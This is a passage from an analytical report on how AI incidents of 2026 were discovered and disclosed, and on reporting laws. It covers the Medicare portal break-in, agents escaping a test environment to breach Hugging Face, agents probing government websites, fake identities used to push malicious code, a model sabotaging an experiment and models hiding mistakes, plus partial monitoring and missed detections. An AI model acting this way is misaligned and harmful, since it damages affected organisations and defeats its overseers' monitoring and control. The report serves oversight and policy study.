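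But the need to check facts does not obviously explain a month's delay. Services Australia began validating the flaw on a Monday and confirmed it the next day. Reconstructing everything an agent did takes more work than confirming a flaw, but a two-line warning in August would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline.

OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, although it had a team in Australia that could have called the government. Fact-checking doesn't explain that choice either. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should in future make sure it was "going through all the right channels".

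The email's wording may have mattered too. It described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Although the email disclosed what the model had read and written, it resembled a tip from a friendly security researcher, and Services Australia initially treated it as one. OpenAI's security team may have been following the usual format for reporting flaws, or somebody may have preferred "vulnerability" to "break-in".

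The released documents can't establish motive because they are the Australian government's correspondence, not OpenAI's. Better evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September, and the dates on which it discovered and reported the incidents at the other organisations. Fear of the consequences would be the more likely explanation if OpenAI took longer to report embarrassing incidents than trivial ones of similar complexity, while a backlog would be more likely if it took about a month to report each one.

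### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on a Thursday, but it did not go to the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre, which works around the clock. Nobody noticed it that day. The security team found it during a "daily sweep" of the inbox on Friday afternoon and began to triage it. After the weekend, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability".

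On Tuesday 15 September, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, helped confirm the flaw. The agency escalated the incident and rated its impact "low". At 5.26pm it notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national digital intelligence agency, and 34 minutes later it took the portal offline.

The news then reached ministers slowly. On Wednesday, officials decided that McDonald would brief the office of Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, at a "regular catchup" the next day. After her advisers heard, Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting. ASD arranged a call with OpenAI's San Francisco security team, but it was set for five days later. A written submission on Friday again described the incident as "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications.

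Gallagher's team informed the Prime Minister's office on Saturday 19 September. That afternoon, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the government's centre of expertise on AI. He replied that it had not, because the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt". Gallagher's representative suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

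The "low" rating was defensible as a measure of damage. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the rating did not reflect the unusual fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. An official could apply the agency's scale honestly and still give ministers little reason to hurry.

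Services Australia also risked embarrassment, because the flaw was in its own ageing portal and its message to ASD was partly a self-report. The timeline contains no sign that this delayed the message, but officials clearly worried about publicity. After OpenAI published six other incidents under its misalignment reporting framework, a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether the Medicare breach would be next. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything public "without mutual agreement". Albanese announced the breach in late September.

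Services Australia has been much slower to report other incidents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* described an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them, or 71%, the agency reported the breach 50 or more days after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's 29 days look less exceptional by comparison, although those cases fell under a scheme with different rules. In a separate audit, the national auditor, ANAO, also found that the agency had only partly implemented effective arrangements for recovering from cyber security incidents.

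Services Australia probably would not have found the break-in on its own either. Kwon agreed that it might not have, though he had an interest in saying so because it makes OpenAI's email look more valuable. The timeline supports him, since it records no alert at the agency in the 83 days before the email. After the email arrived, staff had to establish whether the flaw was real. They later searched the agency's logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. OpenAI and Services Australia therefore both had records to search, but neither had noticed the intrusion when it happened.

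### What the government accepted

On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and accepted all of them. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, so accepting it does not commit the government to requiring such reports. EconoTimes pointed out that the recommendation sets no start date and creates no duty. The recommendation on criminal law likewise asks agencies to "consider options".

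Some press accounts went further than the review. ČT24 listed mandatory reporting among the accepted recommendations, and HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* said Australia would create criminal penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, stayed closer to the review's wording.

Part of the confusion probably comes from a second announcement the same day, in which ministers promised to legislate mandatory protections through new national AI standards. A duty to report is therefore government policy, although the review only asked the government to consider one.

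| Subject | What the review recommended | What the government has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from AI companies | Consider mandatory reporting within a set time | A legal duty to notify the government "rapidly" |
| Protection for companies that report | Explore protections like those for existing cyber disclosures | No specific protection in the ministers' announcement |
| Criminal law | Consider reform, including an offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct | A plan to update the law, with no draft offence |
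| Government systems | Train staff in AI, strengthen basic defences and expose fewer systems to the internet | A stocktake of vulnerable systems by March 2027 |

The government also intends to clarify when its own agencies must report and escalate incidents, because Services Australia took four days to tell ASD.

Reporting is one of six duties in the ministers' plan. The law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists the others as maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation of models, publishing safety frameworks and adapting to updated standards. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quoted ministers as saying they would propose a new regulator to enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

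OpenAI is unlikely to face criminal charges. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics said the agent had broken no current law, but no police investigation tested that claim, and Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked him about it.

### Protection for companies that report

The parliamentary committee on AI that held the October hearing wants to pair the reporting duty with a safe harbour. Australia already has "limited-use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use certain cyber disclosures against the organisation that made them. In a letter to the Prime Minister on 12 October, the committee recommended extending these protections to unauthorised activity that AI companies voluntarily disclose.

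Its final report, with 46 recommendations, went further. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee proposed barring regulators from imposing penalties using information about possible unauthorised activity that companies must give to certain authorities. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company based on what they found. The extension to required reports matters because protecting only voluntary disclosures would cover little once reporting became compulsory.

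Such a rule would lower the penalty for reporting, but companies would still face bad publicity. It might also do little to reduce delays unless the protection depended on prompt reporting. HeadTopics reported that companies making timely reports were expected to receive some protection from penalties, though ministers had not set a deadline.

### Where the legislation stands

As of 2 December 2026, Australia had proposals but no new reporting duty in force. In October, the UA.News article *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News, reported that the government aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and expected parliament to pass it in early 2027. By November, ČT24 was reporting that the bill would not reach parliament until 2027.

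The Medicare timeline gives a rough idea of what a deadline could achieve. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of discovery, counting from 12 August, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. If officials had then taken the same nine days to pass the news on, the Prime Minister's office would have heard on day 66 instead of day 92. The deadline would have saved 26 days but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

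Earlier detection would need better monitoring inside the company, or outsiders with enough access to spot what its staff missed. The committee's final report proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and giving them "employee-like access" to the companies' systems and activities. These evaluators would face the same mass of logs, so it is unknown how many incidents they would catch.

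A deadline that runs from discovery also depends on what counts as discovery. In a review like OpenAI's, it could be when an AI model first flags a suspicious run, when an engineer reads it, or when the security team writes it up. A company facing penalties would have a reason to choose the latest of these. According to Piper Alderman, the government has yet to say what counts as a notifiable "incident" or how soon "rapidly" is.

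## What AI laboratories disclosed in 2026, and how late

Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened. Other AI incidents that came to light in 2026 took between six days and about eleven months to become public. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) lists 18 incidents involving AI agents, some of them simulations, and many of the dates below come from its chronology. Others come from *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an investigation for the research lab Transluce.

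The last column shows the time from the first day of the event to the first public account of it. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Affected party heard | Public | Who went public first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Early signs in late May; OpenAI's role on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI's role by 21 July | 16 July | The victim | 6 days |
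| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Unknown, but weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers | 103 days |
| OpenAI agents intrude on RubyGems | 5 May–18 June | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September | Third parties | Unknown |
| Agents probe three providers of public data | 25 May–21 June | Unknown | Unknown | 23 September | Outside researchers | 121 days |
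| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | The Australian government | 96 days |
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September | The company | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share task files on the public internet | April | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September | The company | About 5 months |
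| OpenAI model uses somebody's leaked access key | 15 May | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September | The company | 124 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | The company | 3 to 4 months |
| A fourth Anthropic incident of the same kind | Unknown | After 30 July | Unknown | By 9 September | The company | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models misbehave in UK government tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | The government tester | 10 days |
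| Incidents at Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The company | "Months" |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotages a simulated experiment | Unknown | Unknown | No outsider affected | 13 July | Researchers at Anthropic | Unknown |

Except for the cases it published on 16 September, OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any of its incidents in the table, although it did tell Services Australia privately. The column showing when the affected party learned who was responsible matters most to victims, but it has the most gaps. Outsiders can give an approximate date only for Hugging Face and Medicare.

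### Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems

The Hugging Face case has the shortest lag because the victim itself noticed the attack. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced the intrusion on 16 July and wrote that the model behind it was "still not known". OpenAI matched the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day.

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a team at OpenAI had seen problematic behaviour "as early as late May", about six weeks before the attack. The warning did not lead to an adequate response. At Hugging Face, security software connected the first signals but did not rate the alert as critical or page the team on duty. Monitors or people at both companies had therefore detected signs of trouble, but the information did not reach somebody who could act on it. OpenAI later published a full technical account, which it checked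 with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike.

The wiki posts are a clearer case of deliberate non-disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* relayed Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said it made that choice because the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A spokesperson also said that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web.

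The first reason is how OpenAI classified the two incidents. It handled the Hugging Face attack under its usual procedure for security incidents but treated the wiki posts as another example of misalignment, for which it had no disclosure procedure. This is consistent with an honest reading of a narrow threshold. But Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders kept the episode hidden while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face, and that fallout would have given them a strong motive to read the threshold narrowly. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart without the company's internal messages.

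The second reason causes a problem even if it is sincere. If a company reports only the first example of each behaviour, the public learns what kinds of things its agents do but not how often they do them.

OpenAI also acknowledged the intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. No public evidence shows when OpenAI found out, so it may not have noticed the intrusion before then, or it may have decided not to disclose it.

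### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic went public first about its own incidents. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for Anthropic's Claude models, and a misconfiguration left the exercises connected to the real internet. In the most serious incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests back to April. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, then found a fourth set of transcripts that its first scan had missed.

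Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it blamed the test set-up and how the test was run more than the models' alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic never changed its account of which system had acted, only of why. A company can therefore report what happened fairly early with little risk of having to retract it, provided that it leaves the cause open.

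Much less is public about the other large developers. The Indian Express mentioned in September that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months after they happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute no real-world incident to Meta or Google. Google's Gemini appears in their record because researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, put it in a simulated workplace, where it disagreed with an experiment and secretly made it fail. The shortage of incidents is weak evidence of how these companies' agents behave, because Lemieux and Abouzeid could only include events that somebody had noticed and disclosed.

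### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

Twelve days after researchers published the wiki posts, OpenAI introduced a standing procedure for such cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, and was published with the first six reports.

After an employee flags a possible incident, OpenAI's safety and alignment teams establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News described in *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

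| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex; may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

Any OpenAI employee can ask for a case to be published, but the company's technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express reported that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Nobody outside the company takes part in these decisions. A published report will cover what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it.

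OpenAI made the change mainly to disclose cases sooner. EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quoted the company as admitting that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Under the framework, it intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. It also argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine, and hoped that other developers would adopt common standards.

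The old habit of waiting could explain part of the delay in the first six reports, but probably not all of it. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, yet one model had uploaded its file in October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the upload. A target that applies only after an employee flags a case would not have shortened that delay.

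The framework's most useful feature may be that it gives every employee a known channel for flagging problems. In late May, somebody at OpenAI saw a problem, but the warning led to no action. A known channel makes such a warning more likely to reach people who can act on it. OpenAI has also told its responders to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Unlike a publication target, that rule could stop an attack.

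### The loosest deadline for the cases that affect outsiders

OpenAI's slow track has no set date for disclosure, and it takes the cases most likely to have victims outside the company. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The Medicare break-in would almost certainly have gone there too. But OpenAI could disclose a case of a model hiding a mistake in a training exercise within six business days, even though no outsider needs to act on it.

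Serious cases justify a longer wait before publication because publishing the details of a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help other attackers. If OpenAI had treated the Medicare break-in as a minor investigation from 12 August, the target for publication would have been 28 August, when the portal was still online and open to attack. Services Australia could have learned about the flaw from the news.

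But that is a reason to delay publication, not a private warning to the victim. The framework's two targets apply only to publication. It puts notification of third parties on the slow track, which has no fixed date. OpenAI could keep a flexible date for the public report and still promise to warn an affected organisation within a day or two, with whatever it knows by then. OpenAI's Jason Kwon accepted that principle at the Australian inquiry.

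OpenAI could also delay disclosing an embarrassing case by putting it on the slow track, since OpenAI itself decides which cases are complex. It has promised to disclose complex cases that meet its criteria, but outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise for cases they have never heard of. Publishing the number of cases on the slow track and how long each had been there would help, without revealing anything about the victims.

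NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reported OpenAI's statement that the first six reports did not cover all its known or ongoing cases, or reflect their full range of severity. Someone who reads only those six would therefore get a milder picture than OpenAI's staff have.

### What outsiders found in public traces

Transluce had no access to OpenAI's logs, so Cable and colleagues used urlquery.net, a free service that visits web addresses on a user's behalf and publishes a record of each visit. Agents had been using it to reach websites that they couldn't open directly. The researchers collected records of about 30,000 visits from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

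The earlier accounts of the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents began in May, but these records contain evidence of activity on outside websites before then. Cable and colleagues found a clear case from 6 March, in which an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as each one failed. They also found weaker evidence from November 2025, in bursts of requests for theme-park figures and Thai government data, but were less confident that these came from the same agents.

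They also found that agents had looked for weaknesses in the University of New Mexico's digital library, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website, and Data USA, a portal for American public data. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks, and none of the attempts in the records seems to have worked. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, seven requests probed the university's site and 12 probed Data USA. Those 19 requests were among roughly 30,000, so a monitor could easily miss them.

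Attribution is the weak point of this method. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents behind the wiki posts were its own. Cable and colleagues tied the Data USA and Australian attempts to those agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but could not directly tie the New Mexico attempt to the same group. OpenAI can look up which of its agents sent a request, but outsiders have to infer it.

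The public records are also incomplete. Users with an account at urlquery.net can make their visits private, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reported that on 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account. If any agent succeeded, its later visits may not appear in the data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), which spent 48 hours on public evidence of the same activity, could not rule out access to sensitive data because records left by some of the agents' methods had been erased or were inaccessible.

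A week after the first study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive. It reported two more failed hacking attempts, on the US Department of Education and on Canada's national archives, and aggressive but less serious probing of sites across several American federal departments and five states. The researchers found no case in which agents had obtained information that wasn't already public. Since one extra archive added this many targets, the list is probably still incomplete.

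OpenAI's accounts and the public traces each include incidents that the other lacks. Transluce found the March activity, which does not appear in OpenAI's first six reports. OpenAI disclosed the file upload of October 2025, which predates everything in Transluce's data. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as a model hiding a mistake in its own notes, leave no trace on a public website, so only the developer can report them.

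### The British tests and their denominator

Neither OpenAI nor Transluce has published a usable denominator, so neither can say how often agents misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did publish one. Between 25 and 28 July, it carried out 122 test runs in which agents had hacking tasks and real internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious run, an agent invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

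Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14%.

The two named models also differed, as the figures that Lemieux and Abouzeid give make clear.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 8 or 9 (19% or 21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 or 2 (3% or 6%) |
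| All other runs | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the totals. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions must have occurred in one run or two, which leaves eight or nine of the ten affected runs for Mythos 5. Because the report gives the total number of runs, readers get more than an alarming story about a fake identity and can see that most runs passed without incident and that Mythos 5 accounted for most of the affected ones.

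The percentages apply only to these tests. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and stated that its conditions did not reflect how the public uses the models. Some of the agents had faulty instructions, although others misbehaved with correct ones. The rate can also vary greatly with the set-up. When Anthropic recreated its four incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. Those runs began from situations in which a model had already gone wrong, so rates much higher than AISI's are to be expected.

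Another advantage of AISI's report is that it covers every run, including the 112 in which nothing happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that a good reporting system would need to count contained cases as well as failures. Their collection has no cases in which an agent behaved well, so nobody can use it to find out which conditions lead to misbehaviour.

### Estimating the dark figure

Nobody knows how many AI incidents in 2026 never appeared in any public record. Repeated searches give some idea of how much a single search can miss. Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four known incidents. When Hugging Face examined the damage to its systems, its first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys it later recovered. OpenAI's count of the organisations it had notified rose from "dozens" in late September to more than 100 in October.

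Partial monitoring is one cause. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's six reports, monitors covered 20% of samples. If a monitor reads a random fifth of the samples and recognises every case it reads, ten cases found would imply about 50 in total. Such a monitor has an 80% chance of missing an event that happens once, but only an 11% chance of missing all of ten separate events of the same kind. Partial monitoring is therefore fairly good at finding repeated behaviour and poor at finding one-off events, which may include a break-in at a government website. It can also be slow to find repeated behaviour. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the monitor took six weeks to catch a model that was writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

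A method that ecologists use to count fish could give a better estimate. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

An overseer could do the same with two lists of incidents. Suppose a company finds 100 incidents in its logs and outside researchers independently find 20 in public records, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company has then found a quarter of the incidents in the outsiders' sample, which suggests a total of

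100 × 20 ÷ 5 = 400

and a dark figure of 285, since the two lists together contain 115 different incidents.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But noisy incidents are easier for everyone to find, so the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would be too high if the company and the researchers looked for different things, for instance if the company concentrated on break-ins and the researchers on probing. They would also have to agree on what counts as one incident, since thousands of posts on a wiki could be one event or thousands. Even a rough figure would be better than none, and OpenAI could help produce it without naming any victims, just by saying how many of the incidents that outsiders have published were already on its own list.

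### Why a company that discloses more can look worse

A company may report many incidents because its agents behave badly or because it searches thoroughly. Suppose two companies each run their agents a million times. Company A's agents cause 200 incidents, and A monitors every run and publishes all 200. Company B's agents cause 400, but B monitors only a tenth of its runs, and finds and publishes 40. B therefore reports a fifth as many incidents as A, even though its agents cause twice as many.

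Publishing the number of monitored runs would correct the comparison. A found 200 incidents in a million monitored runs, while B found 40 in 100,000, or 400 per million. Readers would also need to know how good each monitor was, because B would again look safe if its monitor rarely raised an alarm.

Without those figures, the press tends to count incidents. Most outlets repeated OpenAI's warning that its six reports did not show how often such incidents happen, but ITPro's headline still read "six more rogue AI incidents". Most of the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute to a company come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader who judged companies by that count would rate Meta and Google well above both, even though OpenAI and Anthropic published most of the evidence.

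This gives a company two reasons to disclose less than its competitors. It avoids bad headlines, and it benefits when competitors attract them. Common rules would remove some of the disadvantage of disclosing more, since every company would have to report the same kinds of event. OpenAI has asked for such standards, and would also gain from them because it has the longest list of disclosed events.

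### Whether companies paid for candour

OpenAI reported a break-in in Australia that the government might never have found. The response included a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and talk of a police referral, so the company may at first seem to have been punished for its honesty. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the portal directed visitors to a part of the system that required no login. The agent may have only followed those directions, which is another reason to think the response was excessive. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which could settle the question.

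However, OpenAI had waited at least 29 days to report the break-in, and Australian ministers complained about the delay as well as the break-in itself. The police had also not opened an investigation by the October hearing. The case shows that an honest but late report can harm the company that makes it, though a prompt one might have met a milder response.

In the wiki episode, by contrast, OpenAI said nothing. After outsiders published the story, the company had to answer for both the posts and its silence, and within two weeks it had promised and published a disclosure framework. Describing the posts itself in August would probably have hurt its reputation less, since the posts caused little harm and much of the criticism was about the secrecy.

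Anthropic disclosed its incidents before anybody else did. This spared it the accusation of having hidden something that outsiders then uncovered, but The Indian Express still grouped it with companies that had reported "months after the fact".

A fair test would compare incidents of similar severity, some that companies volunteered early and others that outsiders exposed, and measure the lost customers, investigations and legal fees that followed each. The 2026 cases are too few and too different for that. For example, the Medicare portal belonged to a government, while the wiki had been almost abandoned for a decade.

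The clearer change in 2026 was in the chance of being caught, which is p in the reporting condition. Transluce and the wiki report raised p, at least for agents that leave traces on public websites. A developer deciding in December whether to stay silent about such an agent has to consider that outsiders might find the evidence in a web archive. For misbehaviour that stays inside a company's own systems, p has hardly changed.

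## Legal duties to report AI incidents in the United States and the European Union

Outsiders rarely see misbehaviour that stays inside a developer's systems, so the developer may report it only if the law requires it. California has required reports of the most serious incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. The United States still had no general federal reporting duty in mid-September 2026, according to an explainer from the broadcaster CNA. The European Union has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

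### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it.

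New York nearly adopted the same 15-day deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it along with a duty to report that began only once an incident had definitely happened, as in California. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and a lower standard of certainty. Their version is now in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

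The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
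|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it happened |
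| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First official summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

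The 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois leaves less room to dispute when the reporting period starts. Suppose an engineer reads a log that gives good reason to suspect an incident, and the company takes ten days to confirm it. In New York and Illinois, the report is due three days after the engineer read the log. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define, so the company could argue that the period started when it confirmed the incident and that it has until day 25.

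The report can be very short. All three states' reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES must review every report a developer sends, but SB 53 gives it no power to question the developer.

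All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach or how many reports Cal OES has received. The first figures should come in 2027, when Cal OES must start sending the legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names.

The laws in California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its current wording, has the same gap. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would break the law by not reporting an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it. Even for a company just above the threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

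### Testing the Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether these laws would cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories.

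| Category | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or bodily injury | No death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far less damage |
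| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | The agents escaped, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Open to dispute |

The breach did not meet any of the first three categories because it did not do enough harm. The conduct itself matched the second category well, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents arguably did both, but the damage fell far short of $1 billion.

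The first category requires harm, so if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category unless someone was injured. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should cover stolen models and loss of control even when no harm has resulted yet.

The remaining category, the fourth, applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found three points of doubt.

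Arnold and Llerena first considered whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI was testing hacking ability with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so it could claim the exception for evaluations by saying that the test was designed to produce hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably does not apply, because the test was meant to elicit attacks on set targets in a controlled environment, and nobody seems to have designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

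The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. This breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which Arnold and Llerena consider far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. However, a model that finds an unknown software flaw, escapes through it and attacks a company without being told to is arguably good evidence of increased risk. Almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the danger to some degree, and SB 53 does not specify how much more risk is "material", so a lawyer could defend either view.

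Arnold and Llerena therefore doubt that California's law covered the breach, while Pho reports more definitely that it did not.

### Judging the incident before reporting it

To decide whether the breach was reportable, OpenAI would have had to work out what the agents were trying to do, what the test was designed to elicit and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this information, and that a law should not require a company to have it before reporting. Only OpenAI has the agents' logs and the test design, so nobody outside the company can check its reasoning if it concludes that the event was not reportable.

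Because every condition must hold, a duty to report is also less likely to apply than it may seem. If a company's lawyer thinks each of the three disputed conditions is 70% likely to hold, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The lawyer can therefore believe that the event probably meets each condition and still advise the company that it probably doesn't have to report. The conditions may not be independent, however. Proof that the agents hid their actions would be evidence of both deception and greater risk, and this link would make the combined chance higher.

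This legal doubt lowers the expected cost of silence. If q is the chance that a court would find the event reportable, the reporting condition becomes

r + c ≤ pqF

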